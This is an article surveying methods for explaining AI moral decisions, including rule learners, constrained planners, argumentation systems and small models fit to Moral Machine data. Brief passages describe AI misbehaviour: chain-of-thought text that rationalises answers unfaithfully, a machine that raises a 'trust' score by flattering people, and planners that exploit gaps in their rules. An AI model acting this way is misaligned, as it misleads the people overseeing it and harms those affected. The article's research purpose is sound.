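# Interpretability methods for moral decision-making in AI systems

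## What it means to explain a machine's moral decision

Interpretability methods for moral decision-making are techniques for finding out how an AI system reached a judgement about right and wrong. These systems range from programs that follow a written list of duties to large language models, which learn their behaviour from huge amounts of text and answer moral questions as readily as others.

A patient has told his doctor that he means to hurt his former partner, and a user asks a language model whether the doctor may break confidentiality to warn her. The model's response is yes, with the stated reason that preventing serious harm outweighs the patient's privacy. Someone who asks why the model gave this response could mean several different things.

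Suppose a language model is asked whether a doctor should disclose a patient's threat, and it answers yes because someone could be seriously harmed. People who ask for an explanation may want to know which inputs mattered. If the answer changes when the threat is made vague, the threat mattered. If it also changes when the user writes "physician" instead of "doctor", the answer depends on a choice of words that should make no difference. Others may want to know what rule the system followed. A program that contains the line "disclose if a named person faces serious danger" offers an obvious candidate, but a language model may not have followed any rule that a person could write down. An engineer is more likely to ask which part of the model's long chain of arithmetic produced the word "yes". A suspicious user will ask whether the stated reason was the real one, since the model generates that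 reason as output too, and it can be a good argument for yes without having played any part in producing the answer.

An answer to one of these questions rarely settles the others. Knowing that the threat mattered doesn't show whether the network computes something like danger to a person or merely responds to violent verbs. Language models write moral text that human raters find thoughtful, but Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* that such text doesn't show which features inside the model produced it, whether the decision depended on anything ethically relevant, or how the model would have answered under an untested wording.

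### Moral decisions and the programs that make them

A moral decision is any judgement, evaluation or choice about matters such as harm and fairness. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, take this definition from research on how morality develops in people. It covers both the doctor's choice and the model's verdict on that choice. An artificial moral agent is a program that makes moral decisions with some autonomy. The term includes programs that cannot tell good from bad but were built to behave acceptably, as well as programs that apply explicit ethical rules. Vijayaraghavan and Badea do not consider a further kind, agents with desires, intentions and free will, and the term as used here does not imply consciousness.

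Whether yes was the right answer depends on one's ethical framework, or theory of right action. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese collection of ethical test questions, defines utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if and only if it maximises overall well-being. The doctor would therefore have to weigh the partner's safety against the harm to the patient and to future patients who will withhold information once they learn that doctors disclose it. In deontology, the answer depends on whether a set of rules requires, permits or forbids the act. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) notes that when rules conflict, as confidentiality and the protection of life do here, an agent may have to work out which duty binds most strictly. The paper pays particular attention to obligations that come with a role or a promise and that weightier duties can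 override. A doctor's duty of confidentiality fits this description well, though the example is not from the paper. Virtue ethics is concerned with the character of the person who acts, so the answer depends on what an honest and compassionate doctor would do.

All of these theories can end in yes. The verdict therefore does not reveal which of them a system followed, if it followed any.

A builder can give a program morality from the top down, by picking a moral framework and encoding it, or from the bottom up, by supplying no framework and letting the program learn from its environment, for instance from thousands of human verdicts on past cases. Large language models are mostly bottom-up. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches, so that a program might learn from doctors' earlier decisions but never recommend disclosure unless somebody is in danger. The choice matters for interpretability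 because an observer can work out what a top-down system's framework implies and compare the program's output with it, even without seeing inside. A bottom-up system has no such framework to check against, and it also absorbs whatever inequalities its data contain. Vijayaraghavan and Badea conclude that hybrids deserve the most trust, though they argue for this rather than demonstrate it, and they concede that the evidence in the field is limited.

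### Models one can read and models one has to explain

Some models need no separate explanation. The textbook case is a linear model, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the general field, write as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the case, each k is the weight the model gives it, and a₀ is a baseline. Suppose a program scored the doctor's dilemma this way, with a weight of +3 on the gravity of the threat and −2 on the breach of trust. Such a model is transparent because its weights are the decision procedure, so anyone who reads them has the explanation. But the weights stop being informative when features move together, as the survey discusses. If grave threats nearly always come with a named victim, the model can put the weight on either one and predict equally well.

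When nobody can read a model directly, researchers produce a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate method that describes the trained model's behaviour without changing it. The distinction owes most to Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin. Lipton divided transparency into understanding the learning procedure, the individual parts, and the model as a whole. In the title of her 2019 paper, Rudin tells readers to stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high and to use interpretable models instead. Vijayaraghavan and Badea rank these types by level and ask which level a given agent must reach.

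Mumuni and Mumuni report that more accurate families of models tend to be less interpretable on complex problems, but that readable models perform competitively on simpler ones. This limits the standard reply to Rudin, which is that readable models perform worse. Ranking kidney patients on a few recorded facts might well count as a simple problem. Interpreting a paragraph about a doctor, a threat and a former partner is more complex, and no transparent model is currently available for that task.

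An explanation can also be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. The patient whose secret got out wants a local explanation, while a hospital thinking of buying the system needs a global one.

Post-hoc explanations can be plausible without being faithful, a problem that transparent models largely avoid. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that a post-hoc account may not follow the model's true rationale, and a reader could not tell this from its wording. If the language model said yes to every request containing the phrase "to prevent harm", even absurd ones, its sentence about serious harm outweighing privacy would be plausible but unfaithful. A complete list of the multiplications that led to "yes" would have the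 opposite problem, because it would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody.

The reasons that language models give for their own decisions are also suspect. Many models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two 2023 studies, one by Turpin and colleagues and one by Lanham and colleagues, as evidence that this text often rationalises a decision after the fact. Psychologists have long suspected that people do much the same. In Jonathan Haidt's account of human morality, people make a quick emotional judgement first and come up with reasons for it later.

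### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and most methods for studying their internals refer to the same few parts.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For example, at the word "her" in the question about the doctor, a head might give most of its weight to "partner" and copy information from there. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, so that it responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others.

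Heads and neurons do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the heads add + what the neurons add

This running total is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so a researcher can inspect it at any depth, or overwrite it partway through and let the rest of the computation continue. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The "yes" about the doctor is one such token, and the written reason is a few dozen more. If the reason comes before the verdict, it becomes part of the input the model uses to compute the verdict, so a chain of thought can influence an answer without describing how the model reached it.

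Activations are all the numbers that arise while the network processes a particular input. The parameters are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built a small transformer with about 104,000 parameters, two layers with two heads each, and a residual stream of 64 numbers per position. Its input is 46 tokens listing the characters on either side of a dilemma, plus one extra token whose vector ends up holding the verdict. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Dasdan and colleagues examined, has about eight billion parameters and takes ordinary English as input.

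Developers first train a base language model only to predict text, then train it further on instructions and human preferences to produce a fine-tuned model that answers questions in a chat. Both models have the same architecture, so a researcher can give them the same dilemma and compare them layer by layer. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) uses this comparison to find where a bias entered.

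Ablation is the simplest way to test what a part of a model contributes. The researcher switches off an attention head, a neuron or a group of them, usually by setting the output to zero or to its average, and measures how the answer changes. If the probability of "yes" falls sharply without one particular head but barely changes without others picked at random, that head contributed to the answer. Its contribution may be general, such as helping the model read the sentence, so a careful experiment also checks how the ablation affects answers to questions unrelated to morality.

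### The test material

To study moral decisions in bulk, researchers need cases in bulk, and a small number of collections turn up again and again.

The largest is the Moral Machine. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) set up a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each scenario the car can swerve or stay on course, and somebody dies either way. The scenarios vary nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With everything else averaged out, young characters had a probability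 of survival 0.49 higher than old ones. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by age in 2017.

Researchers dispute what these clicks measure. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, replied that people appear to want lives treated unequally because the format forces them to choose between one group and the other. They ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the results challenge the original interpretation. A model that closely fits the Moral Machine data has learned how people choose when forced to, which may differ from what they would want a car to do.

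The other collections consist of text. ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues assembled, has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the deontology part, for example, a model reads that someone teaches at a high school, then has to say whether a proposed duty follows from that (giving students feedback does, letting them cheat does not). The utilitarian part asks which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. It covers only a small part of utilitarianism, since it never requires weighing one person's welfare against another's. The writers and annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The designers deliberately excluded genuine dilemmas and discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed, so ETHICS leaves out cases like the question about the doctor,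 on which reasonable people disagree.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) includes conflicting norms for the same situation. Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a corpus of short stories, and asked crowd workers which everyday norms each one brought to mind. This produced 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." For a person who punches a friend who stole from them, the rules include both that one should not injure people and that it is all right to want revenge. Workers also labelled the rules and the actions in them along twelve dimensions, including legality, cultural pressure and how many people would probably agree. As Forbes and colleagues state, the judgements are those of English-speaking North America.

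*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) takes its norms from that collection and builds 12,000 seven-sentence stories around them. The first three sentences give a norm, a situation and a character's goal. The other four describe two ways of reaching that goal, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it, each with a consequence. Because both actions reach the same goal, the difference between them should be whether they follow the norm.

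Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell moral actions from immoral ones, and it reached 84% accuracy on stories with unfamiliar norms. Accuracy was 79% on test stories without the words that most often give an action away, although the writers had already been told to avoid morally charged vocabulary. Adding the norm, the context and the consequence raised accuracy to 99%, but the writers had tended to give moral actions happy endings, so the classifier could have relied on the mood of the last sentence. Anyone who uses such data to look for moral concepts inside a model may find mood instead. Newer models do not do uniformly well on these datasets either. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories*, GPT-5 picked the moral action in 98.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 74.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B in 49.9%, which is about chance. On the five-point ratings of Social Chemistry 101, all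 three scored between 50% and 57%.

Researchers also borrow vocabulary from psychology. Moral foundations theory, which goes back to Haidt and Jesse Graham, divides moral judgement into five concerns: care for the vulnerable, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, which covers purity and disgust. *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) is a 30-item form that gives a person a score on each concern. American liberals tend to score higher than conservatives on care and fairness and lower on the other three.

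Some items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ask how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, and others ask for a judgement on a statement. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 464,229 people and found that a statistical model with the five foundations fitted much better when it also accounted for these two types of item. The scores therefore partly reflect how the questions are asked. A later version of the questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations. Researchers who look for exactly five directions inside a language model are relying on a convention that psychologists are still revising.

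### From 2020 to 2026

Around 2020, specialists in machine ethics were writing principles into programs as explicit rules, while language researchers were measuring moral associations in text. In May 2020, *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) scored actions using sentence embeddings, vectors that represent whole sentences. The datasets ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories appeared between August and December of that year. In March 2021, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) described a single "moral direction" in the sentence vectors of BERT, an early transformer.

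In 2023, studies by Turpin et al. and Lanham et al. cast doubt on written reasoning, and Vijayaraghavan and Badea proposed minimum levels of interpretability.

In 2025 researchers turned to the components of language models. Schacht and Lanquillon reported "moral neurons" that respond to ethical content. In October Raimondi and colleagues removed a bias in fine-tuned models' judgements about intention by replacing activations with those of the base models.

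Four more studies followed in the first half of 2026. In January, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the foundations in activations. In February, Goel and colleagues analyzed the internals of their miniature transformer. In March, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories* applied probes, small classifiers that read a property off activations. In June, Dasdan and colleagues catalogued the neurons that moral prompts activate. They ran no interventions themselves but pointed to three recent studies that had steered models by adding a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way.

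## Systems with moral rules that can be read

Some artificial moral agents have their ethics written in a form that people can read, such as a list of rules, a mathematical constraint or a set of competing arguments. The philosopher James Moor called them explicit ethical agents, and *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), keeps the term. An explicit agent represents concepts such as honesty or harm and uses them in its computations, whereas a cash machine is honest only in the sense that its programmers made it count correctly. Explicit agents resemble the transparent models that Rudin recommends, although the readable part often accounts for less of the decision than it first appears to.

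### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

GenEth is a program that turns ethicists' verdicts on particular cases into a general rule. Its makers, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, build on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, in which each duty binds unless another overrides it. A machine needs a procedure for identifying the overriding duty, which defenders of the theory tend to say is obvious in a particular case. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) derives this procedure from the ethicists' verdicts.

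Suppose a care robot's patient refuses his medicine, and the robot can either notify a nurse or keep quiet. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, score each action on two duties, minimising harm and respecting autonomy. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty and a negative one that it violates it:

notify = (1, −1)
keep quiet = (−1, 1)

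The ethicists judge that the robot should notify. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and stores the case as (2, −2), meaning that notifying scores two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. It also stores the reverse, (−2, 2), as a negative example. The rule must accept the first pair and reject the second.

A rule in GenEth is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for every difference between the two actions' scores. The program starts with the lowest possible minimums, here (−2, −2), which accept every case. It then raises them until the rule excludes the negative example. Raising the minimum for harm to −1 is enough, so after one case the rule is Δharm ≥ −1, where Δharm is the first action's score on harm minus the second's.

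That rule is far too lax, as a second case shows (this one is invented for illustration). The patient skips a vitamin, nobody comes to harm either way, and the ethicists want the robot to leave him alone. The positive example is (0, 2) and the negative one is (0, −2), which the existing rule wrongly accepts. No single clause can now accept both positive examples and reject both negative ones, so the program needs two:

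Δharm ≥ 1, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

The rule that GenEth actually learned for medication reminders has the same shape, with benefit to the patient as a third duty:

Δharm ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

The general technique is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Anderson and Anderson chose it over a weighted sum because they had already proved that fixed weights on duties cannot capture how the duties interact.

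To explain a choice, the program finds the clause that decided it and the cases behind that clause. For the refused medicine, the explanation would be that notifying is two degrees better than silence at preventing harm, that a lead of one degree is enough, and that the ethicists' verdict on this type of case set the threshold. A reader can also work out what would have changed the outcome. If silence did no harm, the robot would accept the patient's refusal when notifying led by only two degrees on benefit, but would call the nurse at three.

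When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicists have to add a feature that separates them or widen the scale, which also reveals what they were disagreeing about.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's learned rules by giving five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four domains. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112, or about 85%. Most of the disagreements were about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

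A larger gap in the explanation concerns the scores that the rule uses. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that starts from ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, converts them into scores for six actions on seven duties, and the learned rule then sorts the actions. Liao and colleagues concede that much of this knowledge was implicit and that the robot therefore could not explain its actions. The rule shows why a two-degree lead on harm decides the matter, but not why this refusal was scored as one degree of harm.

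### Planning under a moral constraint

GenEth compares actions at a single moment, but many systems have to plan a long sequence of them. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state, and its value V is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary planning looks for the policy with the highest value. Svegliato and colleagues add a condition:

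maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Here ρ is a moral principle that a policy either satisfies or violates. Compliance has a cost, which they call the price of morality:

ψ = the largest difference, over all states s, between V(s) under the best policy overall and V(s) under the best policy that satisfies ρ

They write ρ in three ways, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory. For divine command theory, the developer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have zero probability of entering any of them. For prima facie duties, every neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay below a tolerance τ. For virtue ethics, the policy may take only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state in a recorded demonstration.

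Svegliato and colleagues tested these on a simulated car crossing a city, where the reward depends on time. The losses below are percentages of the unconstrained plan's value.

| Constraint | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also forbid normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
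| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

A car that copies cautious drivers loses exactly as much performance on every route as one forbidden to drive at high speed anywhere or at normal speed in crowds. A passenger could hardly tell from the car's behaviour which constraint it had. Anyone can find out by reading the written constraint, which is this design's main advantage over inspecting behaviour.

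An alternative is to subtract points from the reward whenever the car does something wrong. The developer then has to decide how many seconds a pedestrian's safety is worth and combine the two in one number. If the car speeds past a school, the penalty may have been too small, the reward for saving time too large, or the map wrong, and the developer can't tell which from that number. Keeping the constraint separate allows a developer to check the plan against ρ. A violation points to a fault in the solver, while objectionable behavior in a plan that satisfies ρ points to a fault in what the developer wrote down, either the moral details or the model of the city. If no policy satisfies ρ, the developer learns before the car moves that the task and the ethics are incompatible. The separation is less complete for prima facie duties, because the developer still has to put penalties for different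 duties on a common scale.

In a small study, seven planning and robotics experts built the same car in two ways, by adding a moral constraint and by altering the reward. With the constraint, every policy was optimal and met the moral requirements, and development took 24 minutes on average. With the altered reward, most policies were suboptimal or broke the moral requirements, and development took 45 minutes. The task suited the constraint method because the requirements allowed one lapse on average, which a tolerance expresses directly. The study also measured how well experts build such systems, but not whether passengers understand the result. The rule "Normal speed is forbidden in a crowd" explains why the car slowed down, but not why it took one permitted road over another, which depends on expected times across the whole map.

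*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies a similar filter to agents that learn by trial and error, removing actions that are likely to lead to a violation of a moral constraint. Because the agent learns its estimates of risk, a person who can read what the constraint forbids may still be unable to tell why the agent rated a given action as likely to violate it.

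### Arguments and proofs as explanations

Argumentation systems explain a decision by showing how the considerations conflict. Such a system contains a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. A group of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack each other and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back.

Liao and colleagues rebuilt the care robot's decision in this form to supply the explanations it lacked. In a simplified version, the argument for notifying the nurse depends on the assumption that the consequences (1, −1) are acceptable, and the argument for keeping quiet depends on the assumption that (−1, 1) is acceptable. Because the learned rule ranks notifying higher, the argument for notifying attacks the assumption behind keeping quiet, and nothing attacks the argument for notifying. The system therefore accepts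 that argument and rejects the other. It can also display the attack that decided the outcome, so someone who disagrees can see which assumption to dispute.

When arguments attack each other in a circle, the result depends on the standard the designer chose for accepting arguments. In a classic example used by Liao and colleagues, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Under the cautious "grounded" standard, the system accepts neither conclusion. Under the "preferred" standard, it finds two acceptable sets of arguments, one for each conclusion. Two equally strong duties that conflict would produce the same structure, so a moral explanation of this type should include the standard used.

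Logic programs return a proof. A programmer might write:

notify if the patient refused, and skipping the dose is dangerous, and no nurse has been informed

A solver combines this rule with the facts of the case, and the chain of facts and rules that leads to "notify" serves as the explanation. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) places GenEth in this tradition along with two related programs, MedEthEx for medical advice and EthEl for medication reminders. It also reports that the logic programmer Marek Sergot objected to an argumentation-based treatment of a dilemma about diabetics because he thought the representation worked badly and did not scale. He instead wrote the case as a logic program with conditional commands that exceptions can override.

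Newer work still has difficulty with scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) combines argumentation with planning. Its test case is whether Hal may steal insulin from Carla, judged under theories that include Hal's self-interest, an absolute ban on stealing, and a rule that permits stealing with compensation. The planner works out the possible futures of each policy, and an argumentation procedure chooses between policies on which the theories disagree. Running time tended to grow as the experimenters added moral considerations, even though the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time.

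### Language models as translators

All of these systems need someone to translate the case into their notation. People won't have time to enter values such as (1, −1) into a care robot during an emergency, and the question about the doctor and the threatened partner is written in English. Because language models handle English well, some researchers now use them for the translation and leave the reasoning to a formal engine. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes this approach, in which the language model turns text into arguments and attacks between them, and the engine computes which arguments survive.

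*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) contains a concrete procedure, though it serves to make training data and not to explain decisions. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, extracts moral dilemmas from four classical works. For each one it writes a logical formula P for the situation and formulas D₁ and D₂ for two competing duties. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then applies three tests:

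P and D₁ can both hold
P and D₂ can both hold
P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Each of these is, at least in theory, a real conflict in which an agent can fulfil either duty but not both.

For the doctor's dilemma, D₁ would be "warn the partner" and D₂ "keep the patient's secret". They clash only if P states that warning her reveals the secret. If the language model omits that line, Z3 finds no conflict and rejects a valid dilemma. If the model adds a line that the text doesn't support, for instance that the doctor has no other way to protect her, Z3 may report a conflict that isn't in the story. Z3 guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but a neural network translates the English into those formulas, so the questions about faithfulness return at that step. A person can at least compare the formulas with the text line by line.

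### Who chooses the rules, and what they miss

Being able to read a rule doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it. Zhong and colleagues list who should define "ethical" among the field's unresolved questions. Anderson and Anderson would rely on a consensus of ethicists and keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists disagree. This restriction is sensible for medication reminders, but it would exclude the doctor's dilemma and much else that people now ask language models. Svegliato and colleagues leave the choice to developers, but urge them to consult the people affected and publish the moral requirements in something like a user manual. *The Jiminy Advisor* proposes a "moral council" inside the machine that uses argumentation to reconcile stakeholders' different norms. The system also has to explain its decisions to the stakeholders, because they may not know what norms the others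 contributed.

A rule learned from cases everyone agrees on can still contradict itself in a case nobody foresaw. GenEth learned a rule from six cases about when a car should take control from its driver. One clause ranks an action higher if it is at least one degree better than the alternative on staying in lane, regardless of the other duties. Another clause does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, taking control would put the car back in its lane, so the first clause ranks taking control higher. Leaving the driver alone protects the child, so the second clause ranks that higher, and the rule as a whole ranks each action above the other.

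Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases are few and expect more cases to refine the rule. Because the rule is readable, anyone can find this contradiction by hand before the car encounters the child. Particularist philosophers would expect such failures to continue however many cases the program sees. As Zhong and colleagues describe the view, ethical theories are only rules of thumb, and each situation needs its own evaluation.

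### The Interpretation Problem

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule written in symbols can be read in an unlimited number of ways, including valid ones that its writers would reject. They call this the Interpretation Problem and argue that no amount of refinement will solve it. Their argument, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, is that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, and a second rule explaining how to apply the first would also need interpreting.

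Badea and Artus's best example is from American football. In the 1890s, players invented the flying wedge, in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules allowed this and had never mentioned skill or flair, but the game's authorities banned it because it was dangerous and made games dull. Badea and Artus conclude that people interpret rules by values outside the rules, and that they often don't know what those values are until something threatens them. If so, a designer cannot write them all down in advance.

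A computer can read a GenEth rule such as "Δharm ≥ 1" in only one way, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, and how much, when scoring actions. A constrained planner is more vulnerable to gaps in its rules, because it searches for the most rewarding plan that breaks no listed prohibition. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a car whose framework takes account of pedestrians but not of wildlife on the road. Such a car could drive at a deer without violating its constraint.

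Badea and Artus think the problem can be reduced but not eliminated, and they suggest several ways to reduce it. The risk grows with a machine's power to affect the world, which they call the Law of Interpretative Exposure. Designers can therefore limit that power, perhaps beginning with a program that only gives advice. By this standard, a care robot with six possible actions is fairly safe. Badea and Artus also want machines to reason explicitly from values such as honesty, ranked by importance, and to aim at a virtuous character instead of following a list of commands. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, repeat this proposal and describe values as a tether between what people mean and how the machine interprets it.

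However, a value also enters the program as a symbol, as Badea and Artus admit, and "honesty" is vaguer than most rules. They consider the vagueness useful because it lets the machine improvise. For some values they propose a measurable substitute, such as "being trusted", which the machine can check against a person's opinion of it. A machine could raise that measure by flattering the person. Badea and Artus cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of a machine that is told to make people happy and paralyses their faces into smiles, and a machine that maximises trust could go wrong in a similar way.

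*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) addresses the same ambiguity more modestly, with a system that monitors customer service conversations. A company's code of ethics requires confidentiality or honesty but does not specify what either means in a given exchange. Programmers encode the clear parts of the code as logical rules, and the system learns the missing detailed rules from cases. Supervisors can inspect the learned rules, so when the system misapplies "honesty", they can find the rule responsible and correct it. This does not resolve Wittgenstein's regress, since the corrected rule still needs interpretation.

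## Small models trained on human moral choices

GenEth learned its rules from the verdicts of a few ethicists. Other researchers fit a model to the choices of thousands or millions of ordinary people and keep it small enough for a person to study. Such a bottom-up model is described by a short list of numbers, which might reflect what mattered to the people who made the choices, or might only be one way to reproduce those choices.

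### Finding what a readable model misses

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, took 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They began with a choice model, which gives each type of character a utility. The value of a group is the total utility of its members plus a weight for every moral rule that applies to the group:

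v = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …

Here n is the number of characters of one type and u is their utility. Each f is 1 if a rule applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the strength of that rule. At first there were two rules, a penalty for a group that the car can save only by swerving and a penalty for a group that is crossing illegally. The values then give a probability:

P(save left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

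Equal values give each group a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the better group about 73%.

This choice model, which has 22 weights, correctly predicted 75.6% of choices in dilemmas outside its training data. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters, given the same information about each dilemma, reached 76.8%. The difference is small, but it suggests that people's choices followed patterns the choice model could not express.

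Listing the dilemmas where the choice model is furthest from the data is an obvious but unreliable way to look for those patterns, because many of the worst cases in a large dataset are flukes. In the dilemma with the largest error, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4% of 649 participants let the people die. The choice model had predicted 11.5%, and in 44 similar dilemmas between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants did so. The model was therefore probably about right and the data point wrong, so revising the model to fit that point would have made it worse.

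Agrawal and colleagues put the problem in an equation:

average squared error against the data = average squared error against the truth + noise

The noise term remains however good the model becomes, so the researchers compared the choice model with the network's predictions. A network trained on millions of choices has averaged much of the noise away. They call the method scientific regret minimization because it counts an error against the choice model only when somebody could have predicted the choice. The network also makes errors, and the method helps only if its errors do less damage than the noise. Nobody can check this directly without knowing the truth, so the researchers assumed it held once the network predicted choices better than the choice model did.

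They then fitted the choice model, listed the dilemmas where it disagreed most with the network, looked for what those dilemmas had in common, added a feature to capture it, and repeated the process.

In the first round, the largest disagreements between the choice model and the network concerned a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. Most participants swerved and hit the animal. The choice model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in utility between a human and an animal. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person, while the network predicted 27% and the actual figure was 30%. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals. A second cluster of errors led them to add a rule favouring the young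 over the old. These were two of six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the scenarios, so the researchers added the other four, and that part of the improvement came from knowing the experiment's design.

Later rounds added contrasts such as doctors against other people, then combinations of a contrast with the crossing signal and the car's course.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly (%) |
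|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0 |
| Utilities only | 71.9 |
| Utilities and two rules | 75.6 |
| Six contrasts added | 76.0 |
| Further contrasts added | 76.4 |
| Two-way combinations added | 76.4 |
| Three-way combinations added | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |

An automatic search did worse, reaching 75.8% accuracy with 181 features. It began with 1,562 features, including every pair and triple of the original inputs, and discarded those with no clear effect. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on about twenty inputs at once, so a search through pairs and triples cannot find it.

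The loop also revealed unexpected patterns, which the researchers tested in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. The rule favouring humans failed when the human was a criminal, so the model needed a separate term for choices between criminals and animals. In the experiment, participants saved a criminal over a dog between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other people over a dog. Another pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal to show whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Participants treated a man in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally when a woman was on the other side, and did the same for a large person when an athlete was on the other side. They gave women and athletes in the car's path the benefit of the doubt. All eight statistical predictions about this asymmetry held.

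The evidence for the remaining pattern is less clear. In the Moral Machine data, people were more lenient towards children crossing illegally on their own than towards children with an adult, as if children were too young to be responsible. The experiment found significant differences in three of the four conditions where the researchers expected them. But the supplementary table in the 2019 version shows participants saving the children more often when an adult is present, the reverse of the original pattern. Either the column labels are swapped or the effect did not replicate.

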